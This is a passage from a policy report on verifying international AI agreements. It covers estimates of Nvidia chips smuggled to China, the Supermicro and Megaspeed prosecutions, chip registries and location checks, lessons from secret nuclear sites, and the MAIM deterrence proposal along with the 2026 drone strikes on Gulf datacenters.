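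The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in China, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. For that year, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. After allowing for chips that buyers import without a dealer, Epoch AI arrives at a median of 700,000 H100e, with an upper limit of 2.3 million.

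The two results are close, but each depends heavily on a guess about unobserved trade. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100e adds little independent support, because both it and Epoch AI's model of the dealers started from the same study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had also acquired about 1.2 million H100e by legal import or domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up

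660,000 ÷ (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 35%

of its AI compute. The ends of the interval give 19% and 57%. The median is also about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share that Alexander expects Plan A's investigators to miss.

However, these chips belong to many owners. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 300 per order, a buyer would need more than 300 orders to collect 100,000 chips. A broker's order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company was large enough that Nvidia inspected the site, though Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled. A government could gather chips faster by taking them from companies that had already imported them.

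Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise there. If China signed a treaty, its police would have to stop this trade, which would probably make smuggling harder. But a government that secretly broke the treaty could give smugglers money, false papers and diplomatic cover, which most of today's dealers presumably lack.

### The Supermicro case

Super Micro Computer is a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) puts the value of the technology they allegedly conspired to divert at about $2.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that this equals roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, more than xAI's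 first Memphis site had when it opened.

Prosecutors allege that the men sold the servers to a company that had no room for so many, and that brokers then sent most of them to China. The specific shipments they describe are smaller, totaling $510 million worth of servers in April and May 2025. When an American official came to inspect servers supposedly in storage, the real ones had already gone to China, and Sun had allegedly helped replace them with non-working dummies.

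Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. On 8 December prosecutors announced a new indictment that adds a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly used his own companies to conceal orders for the Singaporean firm Megaspeed and for customers in China. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a summary written with AI tools, reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and that Chang and Shao are fugitives. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with the three men charged in March.

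### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, which rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. They may not all be in China, and the lower end of Epoch AI's range for this case is zero. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules (Constantin 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*).

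The December indictment names three people and not Megaspeed, but the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into the company. Singapore police are also still investigating Megaspeed and six people over possible false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed such offences, but warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role.

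The new indictment raises the possibility that Epoch AI's total counts some chips twice. In April, Epoch's researchers treated Megaspeed and the company that bought Supermicro's servers as separate cases, but some of those servers may really have been for Megaspeed. Any overlap may be small, however, because servers ordered in another company's name would probably not appear in Megaspeed's import records.

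### Who noticed, and when

The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) gives the American government's account of its investigation. The table combines that account with dates from the Singaporean ministry and the prosecutions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The alleged Supermicro scheme begins |
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department starts investigating Megaspeed |
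| February 2025 | Singapore starts its own investigation, and Supermicro puts Megaspeed's orders on hold |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | American officials inspect Megaspeed, and Nvidia stops selling to it |
| December 2025 | Sun allegedly helps to stage dummy servers for an inspection |
| March 2026 | Prosecutors charge Liaw, Chang and Sun |
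| December 2026 | Prosecutors add Shao and describe a link to Megaspeed |

The first charges came 29 months after the alleged Supermicro scheme began. In that time, a project with enough chips could have completed nine consecutive 90-day training runs. Officials and company staff became suspicious much earlier, but the trade continued. Inquisitr reports an allegation that after Supermicro put Megaspeed on hold, Liaw had Sun use a Japanese company to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao. At the usual eight GPUs per server, that is over 8,000 chips.

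Most of the known leads came from business records and people. The Commerce Department was monitoring possible chip diversion, Supermicro's compliance staff checked the customer, Singapore's police examined declarations, and reporters talked to dealers. Governments were slow to share what they knew. Singapore learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the June inspection, and says it has since received little help in getting information from Supermicro.

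Much less is known about where the chips ended up. Singapore's police know that the servers in their investigation went through Singapore to Malaysia, and have been trying to find out whether they went further. American prosecutors say that the Supermicro servers went to China, and describe some of the customers. But an inspector, or a general planning an airstrike, would need more than a country and a customer's name to find the right building.

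### Registries, location checks and reporting duties

A chip registry is a record of who holds which AI chips and where. Scher and Thiergart suggest starting it from owners' declarations, inspections and the output of chip factories. Inspectors would then count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, but chips sold before the registry began would be hard to add without their owners' help. The dummy servers show that counting cabinets is not enough, so inspectors would need to check serial numbers and see the machines working.

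Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 100 km × response time in milliseconds

A chip in southern Malaysia could respond to a server in Singapore within a millisecond or two, which would place it within 200 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location, usually to a region rather than a particular building.

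The weakest point is the chip's secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location, so the chips would need much better protection against tampering. A chip that is switched off or cut off from outside networks, like those in *AI 2027*'s zone at Tianwan, cannot respond to a location check. Officials would then have to decide whether the missing response was a violation or a fault. Location also doesn't reveal who is using a chip. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad, and Epoch AI leaves chips rented this way out of its smuggling estimate.

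Members of both houses of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible signs that their chips had been diverted or tampered with.

A duty to report works only if the people who discover a problem are willing to report it. Supermicro's compliance staff identified Megaspeed as a problem, but prosecutors allege that Supermicro's co-founder, who had joined its board in 2023, helped to get around them. One insider would find it harder to suppress reports from several independent firms, such as the chipmaker, the server maker and the shipping company.

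### Chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for datacenters, partly because they think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. Such a cluster needs about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. With distributed training, twenty of these clusters might match one site with 100,000 chips. The state would have difficulty getting the chips, and fewer than 20 factories are needed to make the world's AI chips.

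Inspecting buildings would also cover a lot of computing unrelated to AI. In 2024, other kinds of computing used more than 80% of datacenter electricity, and some sites run secret government networks that no state would want to open to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring datacenter construction as well. The smuggling cases support this recommendation, because sales records revealed that chips were missing but finding them requires searching for buildings.

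China's own chip production makes this plan harder, because Huawei's chips don't appear in Nvidia's sales records. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger's 105,000 Ascend 910C chips are about 11% of the supply, which implies that around 950,000 were available by August 2026. At roughly 0.74 H100e each, those 950,000 chips would equal 700,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

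If China joined an agreement, inspectors could watch its chip factories as they would watch Taiwan's, but they would need Huawei's cooperation to trace the chips it had already sold. If China stayed out, other governments would have to estimate its production from outside. A 20% error in the 910C total would be 140,000 H100e, more than the entire 100,000-chip example. Huawei's chips use more power, which makes a secret site easier to find. As China makes more of its own chips, other governments will have to rely more on finding the datacenters that house them.

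### The "dark compute" reports

In April 2026, some news reports suggested that China had an enormous hidden reserve of computing power. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares an official Chinese total of 1,882 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) with the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. China's machines in that ranking had about 0.3 exaflops, less than one six-thousandth of the official total. The article mentions experts who see signs of a "dark pool" of compute, but warns that the figures are not directly comparable.

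Much of the gap comes from the units. The Top500 measures speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for precise simulations, while China's total uses a shorter format. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, identifies the format of an earlier figure in the same official series as 16-bit. The Star's article estimates that 1,882 exaflops would be 120 to 230 by the Top500's standard, which is about 400 to 700 times China's total in the ranking.

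The Top500 ranking also leaves out most AI datacenters, because it lists only machines that their owners submit, and many owners have no reason to do so. One missing machine is Colossus 2, which is publicly known and could perform about 1,460 exaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, 800 times the score of El Capitan, the fastest American machine in the ranking. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links a 33-year low in new Top500 entries to AI datacenters taking up new hardware.

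China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines because of tensions with the United States, but they were hardly secret. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese scientists seemed quite proud of them. In June 2026, a Chinese supercomputer called LineShine entered the ranking in first place. Ma (2026), in *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops, about seven times China's previous total in the ranking. That entry alone would have reduced the ratio in the headline from 6,000 to about 750.

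Even a complete ranking would be a poor guide to AI capacity. LineShine, for example, has no special hardware for the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, and Jon Peddie Research considers it outstanding at traditional scientific computing but comparatively ordinary at AI.

China itself publishes its total computing power, a figure that is supposedly hidden. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that a Chinese state think tank was already publishing a national figure in 2021. By June 2026 the official total for AI had reached 2,185 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026).

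It also roughly agrees with what outsiders estimate. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. If these are 16-bit operations, that equals

1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 million H100s

Epoch AI's figures for the same date imply about 1.9 million H100e, including smuggled chips. The match is encouraging but may be partly luck. The official total was 788 exaflops in June 2025 and doubled in six months, which could reflect a change in what officials count as well as new machines. It is also unclear whether officials count smuggled chips.

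A reserve thousands of times larger than the known total is very implausible on this comparison, since nobody could have made or smuggled that many chips. But the comparison cannot rule out a hidden datacenter of the size that worries treaty writers, because the two totals differ by about 250,000 H100e, enough for two sites of 100,000 each.

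## Secret nuclear plants as a guide to secrecy

Nobody has publicly exposed a large secret AI datacenter, so writers who disagree about whether a state could hide one tend to argue from nuclear history. Those who think a hidden site would soon be discovered point out that foreign intelligence services found Iran's underground plants at Natanz and Fordow and Syria's reactor at Al Kibar. Others reply that these sites were under construction for years before they were found, and that nobody can list any that stayed secret.

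Natanz and Fordow are uranium enrichment plants, where fast-spinning centrifuges raise the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need a few per cent and bombs usually need about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both levels. Al Kibar was a reactor suited to making plutonium, the other common bomb material. Iran and Syria had joined the non-proliferation treaty as countries without nuclear weapons, so they had to declare such sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check them.

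### How the three sites came to light

| Site | Work began | Foreign services knew | Public knew | First major air strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 2000 or 2001 | Suspected by late 2001 | August 2002 | June 2025 |
| Al Kibar | About 2001 | Saw the building in 2005 or 2006, identified it in spring 2007 | American account in April 2008 | September 2007 |
| Fordow | Between 2002 and 2007, depending on the account | "Several years" before September 2009 | September 2009 | June 2025 |

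For Natanz, Carnegie Endowment (2003) gives the earlier starting date and Iran Watch the later one. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced the site at a press conference and often gets credit for finding it. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis disputes this in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He concludes from press reports that American analysts had already watched Iran dig two enormous holes there, and that information about Iran's purchases supported their suspicions. Washington gave the IAEA the coordinates about two months before the press conference. Someone then leaked the information to the exiles, who got the details wrong. American intelligence had also recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the smuggling network that sold Iran centrifuge technology, and left him in place to identify its customers.

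At Al Kibar, analysts found the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (Federation of American Scientists, 2008) traces contacts between Syria and North Korean nuclear specialists back to about 1997. By 2003 U.S. officials thought the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, and in 2005 they learned which region the work was in. A search of images then turned up a large building near the Euphrates, with no visible cooling system or heavy electrical supply. Thin outer walls and a false roof disguised its shape. In spring 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images and recognised a copy of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Construction had begun about six years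 earlier, and by August the reactor needed only weeks or months of testing.

The search for Fordow started from a guess that Iran would build another nuclear plant. According to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), inspectors were already at Natanz, so Iran would need a different site if it wanted to make a bomb unobserved. Fordow, under a mountain near Qom, had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough for a bomb or two a year.

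The Americans, British and French kept quiet about the plant for several years because a half-finished tunnel could have had other uses, and they wanted to wait until nobody could deny its purpose. Iran then sent the IAEA a vague letter about it on 21 September 2009, and the three governments revealed the plant four days later. White House officials said Iran sent the letter because it had found out that the plant was no longer secret. Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009) questions this, noting that one official first said "we learned" and later only "we believe".

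Iran had also announced in March 2007 that it no longer had to declare a plant at the start of construction. The IAEA rejected this. An AI treaty could face the same dispute unless it stated when an unfinished building counts as a datacenter.

### What governments did next

Exposure slowed Iran's programme without ending it. Inspectors entered Natanz in 2003, and Iran suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany. According to NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*, Iran began to back away from the suspension after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president in 2005. By 2009 Natanz had about 8,000 centrifuges, all under inspection. The Fordow plant also survived its exposure. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stopped enriching uranium there but kept the plant.

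In June 2025 Israel bombed Natanz, and the United States then bombed both Natanz and Fordow. The public had known about Fordow for almost sixteen years. *Fordow Uranium Enrichment Plant* reports that the IAEA's chief confirmed significant damage at Fordow, though outsiders could not immediately inspect the halls.

Israel destroyed Syria's reactor on 6 September 2007, a few months after the photographs arrived and before Syria had loaded any fuel. An American official told reporters that Israel had acted "without a green light from us", according to The Washington Times (2008). The US government said nothing in public for seven months because it feared that an announcement would pressure Syria to retaliate. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, blew up what was left and covered the site with earth. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

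### Baker's study of nuclear inspections

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how well nuclear inspections have worked and whether governments could adapt them to AI chips. Mauricio Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, is cautiously optimistic. He looked at agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Soviet limits on missiles and bans on nuclear tests, and found no known major failure in the strongest inspection system for each kind of agreement.

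The earlier systems did much worse. Under the IAEA's original agreements, inspectors checked the sites a country had declared and had little power to look elsewhere. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while these agreements were in force, without the inspectors noticing. In Iraq, some of the secret work took place in buildings next to declared ones. Other governments discovered how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

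That shock produced the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice. But Baker describes it as nearly untested against secret weapons work. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme with a protocol in force. The IAEA also still relies on others to tell it where to look. It has investigated secret nuclear sites in four countries, and its own routine checks did not lead it to the sites in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it started mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers from the Security Council.

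The nuclear inspection system also took decades to build. In the early 1960s, inspectors covered only research reactors. Their work expanded to all declared nuclear sites over that decade, and to secret ones in the 1990s. American and Soviet negotiators relied on satellites in 1972 and did not agree on inspections of missile sites until 1987. Baker therefore wants governments to set up a limited inspection system for AI early, with rules that they can tighten after a crisis.

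Many of the methods would transfer easily. Besides the serial numbers and cameras that a chip registry would rely on, inspectors could use tamper-evident seals, compare buildings with their plans, and watch what leaves the chip factories. Checking a random sample would save a great deal of work. Suppose that a registry lists 200 million chips and a government has secretly removed 500,000 of them from their declared sites. For a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, inspectors would need

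log(1 − 0.9) ÷ log(1 − 500,000 ÷ 200,000,000) ≈ 920 checks

This works only for registered chips, so it would never reveal a stockpile that a government had kept off the registry from the start.

Baker suggests finding undeclared datacenters with satellites, records of who buys datacenter equipment, informants, and inspections of suspicious sites. He would also have inspectors search declared datacenters for extra chips and hidden rooms, and look for secret chip factories. By his count, a government would have to get past at least five layers of checks to use many chips at an undeclared site. But several of those layers are meant to catch chips leaving factories and declared sites, and someone with an old, unregistered stock would avoid every check of that kind. Baker presents the system as an illustration of what is possible, not as a policy recommendation.

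He expects the cost to be manageable. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, and he cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large datacenters worldwide. But a limit as low as MIRI's 16 H100e would cover far more sites.

### Centrifuges and chips

| | Secret nuclear plant | AI datacenter with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Fordow: two underground halls for about 3,000 centrifuges | Rows of server racks, with a larger area of power and cooling equipment |
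| Power | Probably under 1 MW at Fordow | 145 to 180 MW |
| Supply chain | Uranium and equipment from many countries | AI chips from fewer than 20 factories |
| Traces after removal | Radioactive particles | Almost none |
| Innocent look-alikes | Military tunnels, power stations, water works | Ordinary datacenters, factories |
| Planned output | Uranium for one or two bombs a year | A training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days |

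As a rough upper estimate, Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges would need 600 kilowatts, assuming 200 watts for each centrifuge and its share of the supporting equipment. That is less than a two-hundredth of what the datacenter needs. Syria's reactor at Al Kibar is a closer match for a datacenter because both have to get rid of heat. The North Korean reactor that it copied produces roughly 25 MW of heat, about as much as a site with 15,000 H100s. Syria laid pipes up a canyon to bring cooling water from the Euphrates, and American analysts later used them as evidence.

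A large datacenter is much easier to detect by its electricity use or heat than a secret nuclear plant. But foreign intelligence services found the nuclear sites while all of them were still unfinished, by tracking excavations, purchases and people rather than electricity or heat. Those methods would also work against an AI project too small to stand out by its power use, though such a project might require less digging and fewer unusual purchases.

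Radioactivity gives nuclear inspectors an advantage that Baker thinks has no obvious equivalent in AI. Inspectors can wipe a cloth over a surface and find uranium particles after the equipment has gone. At three suspected sites in Iran, they found man-made particles that the government struggled to explain. A datacenter stops giving off heat soon after it shuts down. If the owner removed the servers before an inspection, inspectors would still find oversized power and cooling equipment, but no evidence of what the servers had computed.

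Baker notes that countries rarely have a peaceful reason to hide a nuclear plant, so the discovery of a hidden one is incriminating in itself. Companies, however, have many ordinary reasons to keep quiet about a datacenter, such as protecting a customer's identity. A treaty that required every large cluster to be declared would remove some of this ambiguity.

### People who know too much

There is no reliable public count of the people who built Al Kibar or Fordow, but large AI projects involve many people. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and four co-authors counted 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably omit most of the people who built and maintained the datacenters, who can number in the thousands at a single site.

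Dean's poll for *AI 2027*, which put the chance of a spy or coerced insider among 200 top Chinese researchers at 32%, offers a very rough way to turn such numbers into a chance of discovery. If each person is equally likely to be one, independently of the others, the chance for a project with as many contributors as Llama 3 is

1 − 0.68^(529 ÷ 200) ≈ 64%

For a team of 20 it is about 4%. Real projects would differ because security services watch people closely, colleagues often share the same loyalties, and a spy may know too little to lead anyone to the building. Still, the calculation suggests why a government would want to keep the team small, and what it would give up by doing so.

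Baker and his co-authors propose three ways of learning from these people. First, under a whistleblower scheme, employees could confidentially read some of what their employer had told inspectors and report anything false. Inspectors would meet employees regularly in person, so that a government could not easily silence them, and might offer them anonymity or money. Second, inspectors could interview staff on a narrow list of agreed topics and look for contradictions. Third, national intelligence agencies would keep recruiting spies and intercepting messages, which requires no cooperation from the other side.

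These methods are familiar and need little new technology, so governments could start using them quickly. Baker and his co-authors call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. The first two work best at known companies. An inspector cannot arrange regular meetings with the staff of a secret laboratory, though former colleagues might notice that several good researchers had stopped publishing.

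AI could weaken all three methods. If AI systems take over most of the programming and research, a project may need far fewer people who understand what it is doing. Baker and his co-authors expect humans still to manage projects and to build and repair datacenters. They also suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. A government could try to remove that behaviour, but the people it asked to do so might become informants.

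Inspectors can visit a suspect site only after someone has identified it. Baker and his co-authors treat these inspections as a supplement, because owners may hide a site well or divide the work among many small clusters. The need for political approval can also prevent inspections. Under its older agreements, the IAEA could demand a special inspection, but it rarely did, and it did not do so in Syria even after Israel had bombed the site. The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft treaty could make inspections just as rare.

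Informants may be most valuable for learning what a datacenter is doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can discover the broad outline of a rival's AI work from outside, including its investment in chips and power, but cannot reliably learn the details of its computations. They think a few years of serious effort could produce monitoring equipment that would solve this problem in datacenters open to inspection. A secret datacenter would have no such equipment, so foreign governments would still depend on spies and defectors.

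### Programmes that nobody found

All of this evidence comes from programmes that were eventually exposed. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the non-proliferation treaty. If half of all such programmes had never been exposed, there would be seven more, and the public record would look the same.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few secret nuclear programmes remain undiscovered. A country that builds a bomb usually wants others to know, because the bomb deters enemies and brings prestige. New leaders may also reveal what their predecessors did, as happened to some degree in South Africa and Libya. These are good reasons to doubt that many nuclear arsenals remain unknown, but they are weaker evidence against unknown programmes that a government abandoned early. They also apply poorly to AI. A state that hoped to win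 a decisive advantage from a secret model would want to hide it until it was ready to act, and could use it for research or cyberattacks without revealing its existence.

Some facts about a secret site can stay hidden even after the site is exposed. In early 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. Albright, Pabian and Stricker, in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, conclude from it that construction at Fordow began as early as 2002, as part of a plan to build five nuclear weapons. As far as they can determine, Western intelligence had not known about the site's place in that plan. Their institute had earlier used satellite images to date the start of construction to between June 2006 and June 2007, though it had warned that Iran might have reused older military tunnels. Analysts may therefore have missed the first four years of construction even though they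 knew the site's location when they studied the images.

Dates of public disclosure can also make intelligence services look slower than they were. The Americans knew about Fordow for years before they revealed it, and they may have learned of other sites that they have never discussed. Foreign governments might likewise be watching an AI project and gathering proof while its operators believed it was hidden.

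Foreign intelligence services identified all three plants before they had produced any bomb material, partly because nuclear construction is slow. xAI's first Memphis site, by contrast, could have completed a 90-day training run within about seven months of the start of construction. If analysts had taken six years to identify such a site, as they did with Al Kibar, its owner could have finished more than twenty runs of that length. A gigawatt site takes longer to build, so analysts would have a better chance of finding it before training started.

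Waiting so long for proof would also be harder to defend in AI. Western governments could watch Fordow for years because it was not yet enriching uranium, and each month of construction strengthened their case. A datacenter may already be training a model by the time the evidence is good enough to show other countries. Waiting would be less risky if the project were as slow as the one in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

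## Attacks on datacenters: the MAIM proposal and the strikes of 2026

A government unwilling to wait for proof can try to wreck a rival's AI project early, or threaten to do so in the hope that the rival never starts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the leading AI powers can already do this to one another. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack first and expect to survive. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

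Under the MAIM proposal, a datacenter could become a target without breaking any treaty. The most likely target is a covert project, but a state might attack an openly announced one for the same reasons.

### From espionage to missiles

A state that races to build superintelligence may lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would disable the project before it was finished. If every government knows this, none should try to build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman used much the same reasoning a few months earlier to argue against an American race. Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy on this reasoning, in which states deliberately keep their AI projects vulnerable.

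They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, so that a state can start with the mildest.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and spying on their offices |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrading a training run, or making GPUs fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, or disabling a datacenter's cooling or power plant |
| Physical attack | Striking a datacenter or the power plant that supplies it |
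| Wider hostilities | Attacking many datacenters, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, uses Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, as its model for covert sabotage. It says physical attacks will probably be unnecessary in most cases, and denies advocating them.

The threat works only if the racing state cannot protect its datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that no current defence can protect a building above ground from hypersonic missiles. A state could bury the datacenter, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long. Epoch AI's figure for a gigawatt site is 2.1 years, so a buried one would take roughly six to ten. The cost would rise to several hundred billion dollars, and the owner would still face risks from hackers and disloyal staff.

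"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes several measures to keep the standoff stable. One is an understanding against fortifying datacenters, similar to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed open to retaliation. Governments would also state in advance how they would respond to particular actions. They would stop chip smuggling, so that large clusters stay with states that can be deterred, and build datacenters away from cities. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a company serving its customers.

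Unlike in Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal, attacks under MAIM do not enforce a ban. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would forbid and because nobody could verify compliance. MAIM requires no treaty, and each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. This makes MAIM quick to set up but leaves governments without an agreed standard of evidence.

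### Three conditions for deterrence

For MAIM to deter a government, its rivals must be able to see the project, hit it in time and be willing to go through with the attack. These conditions have to hold together:

chance of being stopped = chance that rivals notice × chance that they can hit it in time × chance that they dare

Suppose a government puts the first two at 80% and the last at 50%. The result is

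0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 32%

so it would have about two chances in three of finishing. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the threat weakens when each part of it is only fairly likely.

The penalty is also much milder than the loss of cities that a country can expect if it starts a nuclear war. If rivals catch a country building superintelligence, it loses a datacenter and some time, but it can try again. If its leaders believe that success would bring them lasting dominance, a one-in-three chance of losing the datacenter may not stop them. Threatening targets unrelated to AI would raise the penalty, but it would also make a general war more likely.

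### Red lines and what rivals can see

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical American superintelligence project in a desert compound, which satellites could easily observe. Foreign governments could find such a site, but Dean's figures for *AI 2027* suggest that they might not recognise its purpose.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines a similar arrangement under the name "Threat of Sabotage". It argues that for deterrence to work, governments need red lines that are clear, communicated to one another, possible to monitor, and related to the activity they want to prevent. Meeting all these conditions at once is hard. Analysts can monitor a limit on datacenter size fairly well, but it would also restrict ordinary cloud companies. A ban on letting AI systems improve their successors addresses the danger much more directly, but a foreign government would need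 a spy or an inspector to detect a violation.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes solving this with more transparency. Rivals could use the threat of attack to demand inspections, and AI systems might eventually check the code at a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative but increasingly plausible. Transparency would fix the problem at sites that admit inspectors, but an attacker would still have to guess about hidden sites.

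*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also notes that projects must be secure enough that terrorists cannot steal a dangerous model, yet open enough that rival governments can watch the work and sabotage it. A company that improves its defences against criminals may unintentionally keep rival governments out too.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes this worry further, although it favours deterrence overall because both sides would slow down. It argues that if the leading projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, ballistic attacks would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. This is especially serious for the United States and China because of their geography. American radar could not show whether a long-range missile fired from China at Texas carried conventional explosives or a nuclear warhead, and officials would have perhaps half an hour to decide.

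### Copies, dispersed sites and repeated attacks

A strike may come too late even when everyone agrees on the red line. As with the airstrike Yudkowsky proposed, the owner may already have copied the model to another city. Developers save copies at intervals during training, so even a strike in the middle of a run might destroy only the work done since the last copy.

The attacker may therefore have to strike repeatedly, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists whether repeated sabotage is viable as an open question. A cyberattack often reveals the weakness it exploited, which the victim then repairs. Bombing doesn't have this drawback, but a project spread over many sites, like Epoch AI's hypothetical 23 sites in the eastern United States, would force the attacker to choose between a partial strike and a very large one. In the MAIM ladder, attacking many datacenters counts as wider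 hostilities.

MIRI's paper does make one point in the threat's favour. If dangerous AI requires very large training runs, these could be relatively easy to sabotage. Such a run occupies thousands of chips for months, and tampering might go undetected, since training often goes wrong for innocent reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues rely heavily on this point. It would be much weaker if the danger came from improving an existing model on modest hardware.

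It is harder to judge from theory whether leaders would order an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls for historical precedents, including sabotage of private projects in peacetime. The datacenter attacks of 2026 provide some evidence about the physical part of the threat, though their purpose was unrelated to superintelligence.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, according to *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, an October article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Water from the fire-suppression systems then caused further damage.

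Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", groups of buildings with separate power and cooling, so that customers can carry on in one zone when another fails. This protects against fires and power cuts, which rarely affect two zones at once, but an attacker can choose to hit several. *The Next Battlefield May Be the Data Centre Down the Road* (2026), an opinion piece by Nhamo, reports that the damage put two of the UAE region's three zones out of action.

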